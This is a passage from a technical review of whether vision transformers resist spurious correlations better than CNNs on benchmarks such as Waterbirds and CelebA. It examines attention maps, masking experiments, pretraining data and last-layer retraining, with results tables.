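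The two cues always match in this training data, while Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples, so ViTs could still be better at learning from exceptions. But all of these transformers used the simplest cue available, despite having global attention. Attention seems to concentrate on whatever the network has learned to use, whether that is a beak, a digit or a forest.

Ghosal and Li made heat maps for a CNN with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the regions that most affect a class's score. The maps covered the bird in majority images and the background in the minority example. The apparent difference from ViT-B's maps could come from the pretraining data, because the CNN, BiT-S-R50x1, was pretrained on ImageNet-1k and ViT-B on the larger ImageNet-21k. A fairer comparison would have used a BiT-M network, which is pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the same mapping method for both models.

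Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) come closer to a matched comparison in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, although they use ordinary ImageNet photographs. They made relevance maps, which divide a class's score among the parts of the image by passing it backward through the network. For the CNN, they used feature maps in place of attention weights. They compared the relevance maps with human-drawn outlines of the object. The overlap score was 62.9% for ViT-B and 62.6% for ConvNeXt-V2, a newer version of ConvNeXt. The share of pixels correctly assigned to object or background was 72.2% for ViT-B and 79.3% for ConvNeXt-V2. DeiT-III and DINOv2 had slightly lower overlap scores than either. By this measure, the CNN used the object at least as much as the transformers did.

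Elisha and colleagues also fine-tuned all four networks to move relevance away from the background and onto parts of the object, such as a bird's beak and wings. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ImageNet networks often misclassify. On classes not used in the fine-tuning, accuracy rose by 8.2 points for ViT-B and 8.4 for ConvNeXt-V2. If attention had already made ViT-B rely less on backgrounds, its gain should have been clearly smaller than ConvNeXt-V2's.

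### Restricting attention at test time

Heat maps only describe what a network does. Ghosal and colleagues also intervened, by preventing distant patches from attending to each other. In the attention formula, this amounts to adding a mask M before the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if patches } i \text{ and } j \text{ are at most } D \text{ apart} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

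The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero and distributes the weight among the remaining patches. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 normally and applied the mask only at test time. As they reduced D, worst-group accuracy and consistency fell steadily on both Waterbirds and CelebA. At a distance of 2, the network misclassified every test image in the smallest group. They based their conclusion about global attention mainly on this result.

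The network was trained without the mask, however. If distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets, a patch at D = 2 can attend to at most 25 of the 576 patches. The later layers then receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. Removing most of a CNN's filters after training would also ruin its accuracy, but that would not show that the missing filters had made it more robust than a transformer.

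The mask also leaves much global communication in place. The class token, which is used to predict the label, can still attend to all patches. Patches can also relay information from layer to layer. At two patches per layer, information can travel 24 patches in twelve layers, enough to cross a grid 24 patches wide. The test therefore measures how much this ViT-B depends on direct long-range attention between patches, not how robust a network trained without that attention would be.

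It is also unclear what kind of failure the mask causes. A network is most likely to misclassify minority images anyway, so almost any damage will show up there first. Misclassifying all of them is worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic error. The network may have fallen back on the background, as Ghosal and colleagues believe, or it may have drifted toward answering "landbird" every time, since 77% of the training images show landbirds. Either would make it misclassify every waterbird on land. The drop in consistency favors the background explanation, because a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. Accuracy in all four groups at each distance would have been more decisive, because only a network that uses the background would still recognize waterbirds on water.

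The idea for the test came from *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), in which Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues also ran a control. When they blocked attention between distant patches in ViTs, ordinary ImageNet accuracy declined gradually. Blocking the same number of connections at random usually did much more harm, although a large ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k was an exception. These networks therefore seem to depend more on nearby patches than on distant ones for ordinary recognition. Ghosal and colleagues reported no such control for worst-group accuracy. If a random mask of the same size also reduced it to zero, the cause would be the number of lost connections rather than their length.

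### Transformers with different kinds of attention

Comparing transformers trained with different kinds of attention avoids testing a network with a mask it has never seen. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows in most of its layers, yet with ImageNet-21k pretraining it scores 87.5% on Waterbirds, within two points of ViT-B. Attention does cover the whole image in Swin-B's last stage, because at 224×224 pixels repeated patch merging leaves a 7×7 grid that fits in one window. But CNNs also combine information from the whole image at the end, when they average over all positions. If the advantage depended on patches exchanging information across the image from the first layer onward, Swin-B should have lost more of it.

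Ghosal and Li tested two further designs, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) lets each patch attend to a lower-resolution version of the whole grid. The Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) has an architecture modified to withstand adversarial attacks, image corruption and other changes in the test data. All seven networks classified every training image correctly.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
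|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-base | 85.5 | 92.7 | 66.5 |
| RVT-small | 21.8 | 90.2 | 67.8 |
| RVT-tiny | 8.9 | 87.8 | 48.2 |
| PVT-Large | 60.9 | 89.9 | 56.9 |
| PVT-Medium | 43.7 | 89.3 | 57.5 |
| PVT-Small | 23.9 | 88.8 | 49.2 |
| PVT-Tiny | 12.7 | 85.1 | 34.5 |

With the same pretraining dataset, the three BiT-S networks score between 60.3% and 64.9%. Every PVT scores below that range, even though its attention spans the whole image, while the two larger RVTs score slightly above it. Swin-Small, which restricts attention to windows, also beats every PVT, at 62.5%. Whether a model uses self-attention therefore predicts very little about its score here. RVT-small and DeiT-S both use self-attention, have 21.8 million parameters each, and share the same pretraining dataset, but RVT-small scores 67.8% and DeiT-S 46.7%. The 21-point difference must come from other parts of the design or from the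 training recipe.

RVT's modifications help on the robustness tests they were meant for, but it still misclassifies a third of the images in its worst Waterbirds group. Ghosal and Li conclude that robustness to occlusion, perturbation or a shift in the data does not guarantee robustness to spurious correlations.

### What individual patches contribute

Another way to test the hypothesis is to keep the architecture fixed and change only the training. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, did this with three versions of ViT-B/16. One had learned from labels, one with DINO (a method in which a network learns without labels from another copy of itself), and one by reconstructing missing parts of images, a method called MAE. A transformer can process a sequence of any length, so Kang and colleagues could simply delete a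 patch instead of painting over it. They removed each of the 196 patches in turn and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here ŷ is the confidence with all patches and ŷ₋ₖ is the confidence without patch k. One of the two measures divides the largest Δ outside the object's bounding box by the largest Δ inside it, and the other divides the averages in the same way. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings influence the prediction more than the object does.

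On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the ratio of the largest effects averaged 0.64 for the network trained on labels, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. The ratio of the averages gave the same order, at 0.54, 0.61 and 0.33. The values vary widely from image to image, but DINO's averages are little more than half those of the other two networks, even though all three have identical attention layers. How much a ViT relies on an object's surroundings evidently depends largely on its training.

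Some of the influential patches outside the box showed watermarks. In sports photographs, they often showed the person and not the small ball that gave the image its label. The method works well for compact cues like these, but it probably underestimates the influence of a background like those in Waterbirds. A lake covers dozens of patches, so deleting one leaves all the others as evidence for "waterbird". The method also can't settle how transformers compare with CNNs, because a CNN needs a complete grid and has no patches to delete.

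A patch's vector can also fail to represent what is at the patch's location. In a study of five pretrained ViTs, *UniRefiner* (2026) describes patch vectors that encode the context of the whole scene instead of local content. (It calls these patches "spurious", meaning out of place, not spuriously correlated with a label.) *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports the reverse problem, in which information about the object spreads into background patches. From the start of training, the patches most similar to the class token were mostly in the background. The paper attributes this to long-range attention combined with labels that apply only to the whole image. Restricting attention to windows improved a score for whether the highlighted patches lie on the object, but slightly lowered accuracy.

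That last result counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, because long-range attention here blurred the boundary between object and background. It doesn't show that the network used the background to choose its label, since a background patch that has taken in information about a bird can still support the right answer. A heat map that attributes a patch's content to its position can make a network appear to rely on the background when it is using the object, or the reverse. Rollout corrects for this mixing of information between patches only to the extent that the attention weights capture it.

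### The dispute over self-attention

Researchers were arguing about attention and robustness before anyone compared the two families on Waterbirds. Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which is similar in size. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet-1k, the two had almost the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, 76.8% and 76.9%. They then tested both models on ImageNet-A, on ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and other corruptions) and on Stylized-ImageNet, where an altered texture conflicts with the object's shape. To test whether the training recipe explained the differences, they also trained ResNet-50 with DeiT's full recipe and with the best mixture of the two recipes they could find.

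| Network and recipe | ImageNet-A, accuracy | ImageNet-C, error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best mixture | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Since DeiT-S stayed ahead, they credited its self-attention-like architecture and called the recipe's effects subtle. The recipe seems to matter more than that, because in their own results the best mixture closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two tests. With 300 passes and a larger ResNet-101 of similar ordinary accuracy, DeiT-S led by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, but by 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

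Two further experiments suggest that architecture contributes to the advantage. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S reached 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 12.2% for DeiT-S itself. A hybrid that fed the output of a small ResNet into a small DeiT outperformed ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet. But besides using attention, a DeiT cuts the image into patches and has fewer normalization steps and nonlinear functions than a ResNet, and none of these comparisons separates the effects of these differences.

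Bai and colleagues did not test reliance on backgrounds. The usual test at the time was ImageNet-9, which replaces the background of an ImageNet photograph with one from the same class or from a random class. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures reliance on the background. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), Paul and Chen describe attention as crucial for robustness, but the drop was 7.3 points for ResNet-50 and 6.8 for the much larger ViT-L/16.

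Pinto and colleagues ran the same test on more recent networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The drop was between 2.9 and 3.6 points for the three ConvNeXts, between 4.0 and 4.5 for the ViTs and Swins, and between 4.5 and 7.0 for the BiTs. The ConvNeXts, which have no attention, were therefore the least affected by a change of background. ViT-L/16 dropped by 4.0 points, compared with 6.8 in Paul and Chen's test. These two results for the same architecture differ by far more than Paul and Chen's results for their ViT and ResNet, presumably because of training or image preprocessing.

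On images where texture and shape conflict, Pinto and colleagues again found no consistent advantage for attention. ViT-L/16 had the highest accuracy at 47.2%, but ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B both scored about 31%, and Swin-B scored 27.0%. They concluded that self-attention alone may not be enough to avoid such biases. I would not put much weight on the exact order of the models in the background test, because Bell and colleagues found that an ImageNet test of this kind met none of their conditions for a useful benchmark. The background test is still evidence against a general rule that attention makes networks ignore backgrounds.

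*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct challenge to Bai and colleagues, and two of the same researchers worked on it. They and their colleagues trained CNNs and DeiT-S on ImageNet-1k using DeiT's own recipe of 300 passes through the data, with about equal computation for each model. They began with a ResNet that applies each filter to a single channel, which matched DeiT-S in ordinary accuracy but was much less robust. They then added transformer features other than attention. The results below also include tests on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch.

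| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C, error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified ResNet | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| The same with 16×16 patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| Also with 11×11 filters and fewer nonlinear and normalization layers | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

With the image cut into patches, the CNN beat DeiT-S on three of the four robustness tests, and with the other changes it led on all four. Three more CNN designs gave similar results. Adding other parts of the transformer to a CNN could therefore close the gap that in 2021 had looked like the effect of self-attention. BiT has neither patches nor large filters, so the ViTs and BiTs that Ghosal and colleagues compared on Waterbirds differ in these parts as well as in attention.

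Wang and colleagues did not test a spurious correlation in the training data, and RVT is a reason not to assume that their result carries over to one. But their CNNs and DeiT-S use the same pretraining dataset, the same training recipe and roughly the same amount of computation, so fine-tuning them on Waterbirds would come much closer to isolating the effect of attention than comparing ViT with BiT does.

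## How much the pretraining data explains

ViT-B and BiT were pretrained on the same dataset, but its size could still explain part of ViT-B's lead if transformers gain more than CNNs do from large pretraining datasets. The journal version by Ghosal and Li has the data to check this. They fine-tuned twelve networks on Waterbirds (three sizes each of DeiT-III, Swin, BiT and ConvNeXt), once from ImageNet-1k weights and once from ImageNet-21k weights. All 24 classifiers fitted the training set perfectly, so any differences in their test scores reflect how well they generalize.

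### Four families and two pretraining sets

These are the worst-group accuracies for the largest network in each family:

| Network | Type | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | transformer | 61.7 | 87.5 | 25.8 |
| DeiT-III-B | transformer | 69.6 | 82.5 | 12.9 |
| BiT R50x3 | CNN | 60.3 | 80.5 | 20.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 66.1 | 76.7 | 10.6 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k helped all four networks, by 17.4 points on average. Architecture mattered much less. The two transformers led the two CNNs by an average of about 2.5 points with ImageNet-1k and 6.4 points with ImageNet-21k. The pretraining set accounts for 84% of the variance in the eight scores, and the choice between transformer and CNN accounts for 5%. Most of the rest is variation between networks of the same type.

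To see whether transformers use data better, we need to compare the two gains. Writing T and C for the average scores of the transformers and the CNNs, the extra gain of the transformers is

$$(T_{21k}-T_{1k})-(C_{21k}-C_{1k}) = (85.0-65.65)-(78.6-63.2) = 3.95$$

With only two networks of each type, this 4-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so the true difference could easily be zero or favor the CNNs. Gains within each type vary by far more than 4 points. Swin-B gained twice as much as DeiT-III-B, and BiT R50x3 almost twice as much as ConvNeXt-B. BiT, a CNN, also gained more than DeiT-III, a transformer. If the 4-point difference is real, it equals almost half of ViT-B's lead over BiT.

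Including the smaller networks makes the transformers' extra gain look bigger. Over all sizes, the transformers trail the CNNs by 1 point with ImageNet-1k and lead by about 6 with ImageNet-21k. Almost all of this 7-point change comes from Swin. The average gain from ImageNet-21k was 24.8 points for Swin, 14.8 for BiT, 11.7 for DeiT-III and 7.9 for ConvNeXt. Without Swin, the transformers' gain is 11.7 points and the CNNs' is 11.3. Swin's attention is mostly local, so global attention is unlikely to explain its large gain.

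The answer also depends on which networks represent each type. In the preprint, the older DeiT-B scored 44.6% when pretrained on ImageNet-1k, 25 points below DeiT-III-B, which has nearly the same design and was pretrained on the same images. If DeiT-B replaced it in the table, transformers would look far more dependent on a large dataset. The larger ConvNeXt that Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned from ImageNet-21k weights scored 88.9%, 12 points above the ConvNeXt-B in the table. Substituting that score would cut the transformers' lead from 6.4 points to 0.3.

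In all four families, the middle-sized network scored highest with ImageNet-1k pretraining, and the largest scored highest with ImageNet-21k. Some margins are tiny (0.2 points for DeiT-III with ImageNet-1k), but the agreement across families is suggestive. Ghosal and Li relate this pattern to earlier work on CNNs, which found that making a network much larger than it needs to be to fit the training set can increase its errors on minority groups. They argue that a larger pretraining dataset counteracts this effect, and if they are right, it does so for both transformers and CNNs.

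Outside Waterbirds, some evidence suggests that transformers depend more on data. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) concluded, after more than 1,500 training runs on classification, object detection and other tasks, that ViTs are more sensitive than CNNs to the amount of pretraining data and the number of parameters. However, it did not test spurious correlations, and the published networks it compared also differed in pretraining method. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) is more directly relevant. It tests ImageNet classifiers on images that contain a misleading cue but not the object. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k made ViTs, ConvNeXt-L and EfficientNetV2 (another CNN) less vulnerable to these cues, so both types again benefited.

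### The smaller effect on CelebA

On the gray-hair version of CelebA, Ghosal and Li compared only DeiT-III and BiT.

| Network | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 87.2 | 93.7 | 6.5 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 86.7 | 90.9 | 4.2 |
| DeiT-III-Small | 85.8 | 88.7 | 2.9 |
| BiT R50x3 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 1.5 |
| BiT R101x1 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 4.9 |
| BiT R50x1 | 83.1 | 87.7 | 4.6 |

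They conclude that transformers benefit more from a large pretraining dataset, citing gains of 6.5 points for DeiT-III-Base and 1.5 for BiT R50x3, the largest and smallest in the table. But the two smaller BiTs gained more than the two smaller DeiT-IIIs, and the family averages differ only slightly, at 4.5 points for DeiT-III and 3.7 for BiT. That difference is small because of the revised ImageNet-1k scores for the two smaller BiTs. With the preprint's scores, the transformers would be clearly ahead.

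On Waterbirds, the two families rank in the opposite order, with BiT gaining 14.8 points and DeiT-III 11.7. I don't think the two benchmarks support a general claim that transformers benefit more from the same data.

### Training without pretraining

To compare the architectures without pretraining, Ghosal and Li also trained three ViTs and three BiTs on Waterbirds from random weights. All six reached 100% training accuracy but had worst-group test accuracy near zero. The published values range from 0.01 to 0.1. Some of these may be fractions rather than percentages, since one correct image in a group of 642 would already be 0.16%, but even then no network would exceed 10%.

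Average test accuracy was 63% to 73% for the ViTs and 54% to 59% for the BiTs. A classifier that uses only the background would score 50%. The ViTs' higher average accuracy did not help them in the worst group. Self-attention evidently does not by itself protect against the spurious correlation when the network has only 4,795 images to learn from. We can't conclude much else about architecture from this experiment, because these networks probably never learned to recognize birds well enough for a preference between bird and background to matter.

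Pretraining seems to matter less when the benchmark is large. Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and from several kinds of ImageNet-1k pretraining, then refitted the final layer on balanced data. The network trained from random weights was uncompetitive on Waterbirds. It also did worse than the pretrained networks on CelebA, but by a much smaller margin. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, which is probably enough for a network to learn much of what it needs about hair without ImageNet.

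### Learning more from each counterexample

A simplified model shows how pretraining could raise worst-group accuracy. Suppose the network adds up three terms and answers "waterbird" if the sum is positive:

$$f(x) = w_c\,c(x) + w_s\,s(x) + m(x)$$

Here c(x) is the core feature, +1 for a bird that looks like a waterbird and −1 for one that looks like a landbird. The spurious feature s(x) is +1 for water and −1 for land. The weights w_c and w_s are positive, and m(x) is a memorized correction that applies only to particular training images.

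In the majority groups, c and s have the same sign, so fitting these images does little to determine which one the network relies on. For a waterbird on land, the sum is w_c − w_s + m(x). The network can fit such an image in training either by making w_c larger than w_s or by memorizing the image through a large enough m(x). Only the first helps on new images, because m(x) is zero for them.

Whether it is easier for a network to learn c(x) or to memorize the exceptions depends on how well it can already compute c(x). A network that starts with random weights has only a few thousand pictures from which to learn the difference between a gull and a crow, so memorizing 56 exceptions is easier. A pretrained network may already respond to webbed feet or the shape of a beak. If so, a modest change in its weights fits many exceptions at once, and training on one exception helps it classify the others.

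Ghosal and Li fine-tuned models on random subsets of Waterbirds to test how much the number of examples matters. A quarter of the training set has 1,199 images, including 13 waterbirds on land and 47 landbirds on water. A tenth has 480 images, including 5 waterbirds on land and 20 landbirds on water. All the subset runs used ImageNet-21k weights. For comparison, the last column of this table gives the scores of models pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned on the full training set.

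| Network | 21k, all images | 21k, a quarter | 21k, a tenth | 1k, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 82.5 | 71.7 | 60.6 | 69.6 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 80.8 | 67.2 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DeiT-III-Small | 76.2 | 63.7 | 54.9 | 65.1 |
| BiT R50x3 | 80.5 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 60.3 |
| BiT R101x1 | 77.5 | 65.2 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
| BiT R50x1 | 75.1 | 63.1 | 49.3 | 63.5 |

The second and fourth columns of scores differ by at most 2.6 points. For every network, ImageNet-21k weights fine-tuned on a quarter of Waterbirds give about the same worst-group accuracy as ImageNet-1k weights fine-tuned on all of it. For both the transformers and the CNNs, switching to the larger pretraining set therefore raised accuracy on this benchmark about as much as quadrupling the fine-tuning data. This fits the idea that pretraining lets a network learn more from each counterexample.

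DeiT-III's average lead over BiT grows from 2.1 points to 4.1 and then to 6.3 as the training set shrinks, so DeiT-III does seem to cope better with very few examples. Its lead is also larger with ImageNet-1k weights, at 5.3 points, than with ImageNet-21k weights. For this pair of families, the transformer's advantage is greatest when training or pretraining data is scarce, so it doesn't need a huge pretraining set to outperform BiT. DeiT-III's heavy augmentation in pretraining may contribute to this.

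The scores for the smallest subset may be unreliable. They must depend a good deal on which five waterbirds on land the subset includes, and the published table doesn't show how much the scores vary over repeated draws. The paper's text also gives the drop from a quarter to a tenth of the data as 7.3 points for DeiT-III and 14.2 for the smallest BiT, but neither figure matches the table.

BiT R50x1 scored 49.3% when trained on a tenth of the training set. Its result was similarly near random in the earlier experiment, which removed 90% of the waterbirds on land and kept all other images. Both training sets have about five waterbirds on land. Keeping thousands of ordinary images seems to have made little difference, so the number of counterexamples probably limits worst-group accuracy more than the total number of images does.

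None of these tests varied the number of counterexamples for networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Such a test would show whether the factor of four holds with other numbers of counterexamples, or whether weaker pretraining makes a network fail faster as counterexamples become rarer.

### Amount and content

The larger ImageNet also has far more classes, and Izmailov and colleagues point out that these include many of the bird types in Waterbirds. A network pretrained on it has therefore already been trained on a harder version of the benchmark's task, with labels and without the artificial correlation. Fine-tuning their ConvNeXt on Waterbirds barely improved its features. They advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

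Some of the bird photographs in Waterbirds may also be in the pretraining data. They come from CUB, and Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with those in ImageNet. It advises caution with any network pretrained on ImageNet or on images from the photo site Flickr, because the pretraining set may include CUB's test images. Waterbirds puts the birds on new backgrounds, but a network could still have seen the same bird in the same pose. This overlap could inflate scores across the benchmark, but it is less likely to favor transformers over CNNs, since ViT-B and BiT-M were pretrained on the same dataset.

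CelebA offers a rough check on how much the bird classes matter, since ImageNet's labels are presumably less relevant to gray hair than to birds. Moving to ImageNet-21k adds far fewer points on CelebA than on Waterbirds, but the networks also made fewer errors on CelebA to begin with. Across the six DeiT-III and BiT networks, the move removed an average of 38% of the worst-group errors on Waterbirds and 29% on CelebA. The substantial reduction on CelebA suggests that familiarity with birds explains only part of the improvement on Waterbirds.

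Comparing pretraining sets from different sources is another way to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its content. In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet, networks pretrained on SWAG, a much larger collection of images labeled by their hashtags, and networks pretrained on SWAG and then ImageNet. They froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using the ordinary biased Waterbirds training set. The CNNs were RegNetYs.

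| Network | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 87.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | not tested | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 64.6 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| RegNetY-32GF | 67.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| RegNetY-128GF | not tested | 84.4 | 87.4 |

When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the two families score about the same. Pretraining on SWAG instead raised the two ViTs by 10 and 12 points and the two RegNetYs by 16 each, so here the CNNs gained more from the larger dataset. With SWAG alone, the best RegNetY leads the best ViT by 2.3 points. The ViTs move ahead only after further training on ImageNet, which added about 8 points for each of the two largest ViTs and at most 3 for any RegNetY.

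Mehta and colleagues conclude that high-capacity transformers do better than high-capacity CNNs. This holds for their best networks, but the ranking reverses with pretraining on SWAG alone. The effect of the final training step is also hard to attribute to the amount of data, because ImageNet is tiny compared with SWAG. ImageNet's cleaner labels, its bird classes or the details of the extra training could each have helped. These scores come from frozen networks, so they may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

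Further training on ImageNet does not always make a network more robust. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k after ImageNet-21k made networks more vulnerable to spurious features again. This result probably differs from those on Waterbirds because the paper's benchmark uses misleading cues from ImageNet-1k itself. Training on that dataset teaches a network those cues, while for Waterbirds it mainly provides more examples of objects, including birds.

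Experiments with CLIP also suggest that the choice of images matters as much as their number. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It can then classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) pretrained CLIP networks on six collections of captioned images and tested them on several kinds of shifted data. No collection was best on all of them, and mixing collections tended to produce less robust networks than using the best one alone. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares how much published CLIP networks rely on backgrounds and finds that the quality of the pretraining data matters as much as the size of the network.

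Pretraining can also introduce the correlation that a benchmark tests. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) evaluates OpenAI's original CLIP network, pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs, on Waterbirds. CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds correctly on land but 90.5% on water. Since it had not trained on the Waterbirds training set, its preference for matching backgrounds must come from pretraining, where pictures of seabirds presumably often showed the sea. The paper's own network, CLIPpy, was less sensitive to the background after pretraining on only 12 million images. CLIPpy differs from CLIP in more than its data, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer images are better, but CLIP's results show that pretraining on many images is not enough to prevent reliance on the background.

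### Pretraining with and without labels

Evidence from CNNs suggests that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning to describe images well, which labels help with but are not essential for. Besides a randomly initialized ResNet-50, Izmailov and colleagues tested four versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k, one with labels and three without, using DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The last two methods train a network to produce similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same image. The version trained on labels was the best overall, but the others were close behind. This is evidence against the idea that ImageNet-21k helps mainly because its labels name so many birds, since pretraining without labels should then be much worse. Goldblum and colleagues even found that, on their more general tasks, methods without labels did better than supervised pretraining when the datasets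 were of similar size.

For transformers, the pretraining method also affects where attention falls. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) measured the share of the class token's last-layer attention that fell inside a box around the bird. For a small ViT pretrained with DINO, that share was 68.9% on Waterbirds. DeiT-S, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same ImageNet-1k images but with labels, located the objects poorly.

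Changing only the pretraining data can have an even larger effect. Rammohan and colleagues compared two CLIP networks with the same architecture and training objective, one pretrained on about two billion image-caption pairs (LAION-2B) and the other on OpenAI's 400 million. The point of highest attention fell inside the box in 81.5% of Waterbirds images for the LAION-2B network and in only 17.2% for the OpenAI network. Pretraining data can therefore make a transformer's attention heat map look good or bad without any change to the attention mechanism.

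More attention to the bird does not guarantee better accuracy, though. In the DINOv2 family of ViTs, the larger networks directed less of their attention to the bird than the smaller ones. Yet a linear classifier on the largest network's features had a worst-group accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 72.7% for the smallest. The larger networks seem to extract more useful information from each patch, which more than offsets their greater attention to the background.

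### The same pretraining data for both architectures

Some CLIP networks allow a more closely matched comparison than ViT and BiT, because the same project pretrained both ViTs and ConvNeXts on LAION-2B with the same kind of objective. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) tests two of them on general robustness measures. It also tests a ViT pretrained on DFN-2B, a dataset of similar size filtered to remove less useful image-caption pairs. The table gives results in percent. FPR is the share of unfamiliar images that the network misclassifies as familiar, so lower is better.

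| Network | Pretraining data | Accuracy | FPR | Shape robustness | Color robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 64 | 64 | 60 | 67 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | LAION-2B | 64 | 64 | 59 | 67 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 70 | 52 | 66 | 73 |

With the same pretraining data, ViT and ConvNeXt score almost the same on these measures, though the ViT was clearly better at matching images with captions (84% to 72%). Keeping the ViT and changing the dataset changed the results by 6 to 12 points. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on a filtered set of 400 million pairs reached 67% accuracy, 3 points more than the one pretrained on two billion unfiltered pairs.

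Larger networks pretrained on LAION-2B show no transformer advantage either. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), ConvNeXt-Large scored 75.2% on ImageNet and ViT-L/14 scored 74.8%. At the next size up, the scores were 78.6% and 77.3%, respectively. On a test with synthetic images, ConvNeXt was ahead at both sizes, by almost ten points at the larger one.

These tests measure general robustness, not how the networks would respond to a correlation in their fine-tuning data. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a family of models pretrained without labels that includes both ViTs and ConvNeXts, but it also evaluates general robustness rather than Waterbirds or CelebA. Still, if attention made networks substantially better at ignoring misleading cues given enough pretraining data, at least some of that advantage should have appeared with two billion images. It mostly did not appear in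 the CLIP comparisons, where both architectures learned from the same images.

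## What ConvNeXt and last-layer retraining show about learned features

A network can score badly on its worst group because of its feature extractor or its last layer. The feature extractor is all the layers before the last one, which turn the image into a feature vector. In all the networks compared here, the last layer is linear, so it multiplies each number in that vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector lacks the information needed to tell a gull from a crow, changing these weights won't help. The network makes much the same mistakes when the vector describes the bird well but the last layer gives more weight to the water behind it, but in that case new weights would correct them.

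Giving both networks well-chosen last-layer weights should eliminate ViT-B's lead over BiT if the lead comes from their original last-layer weights, but not if it comes from better core features.

### Birds on a gray background

To look for the cause, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k on four versions of Waterbirds. They tested each resulting model on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain gray background.

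| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with the matching background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% (the standard dataset) | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third row shows most clearly that a network can learn to recognize the birds even when the background outweighs them in its predictions. The network in that row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassified most of its worst group. When the background was removed, it correctly classified at least 94% of each kind of bird, only 1.5 points less than a network trained only on images of birds without backgrounds.

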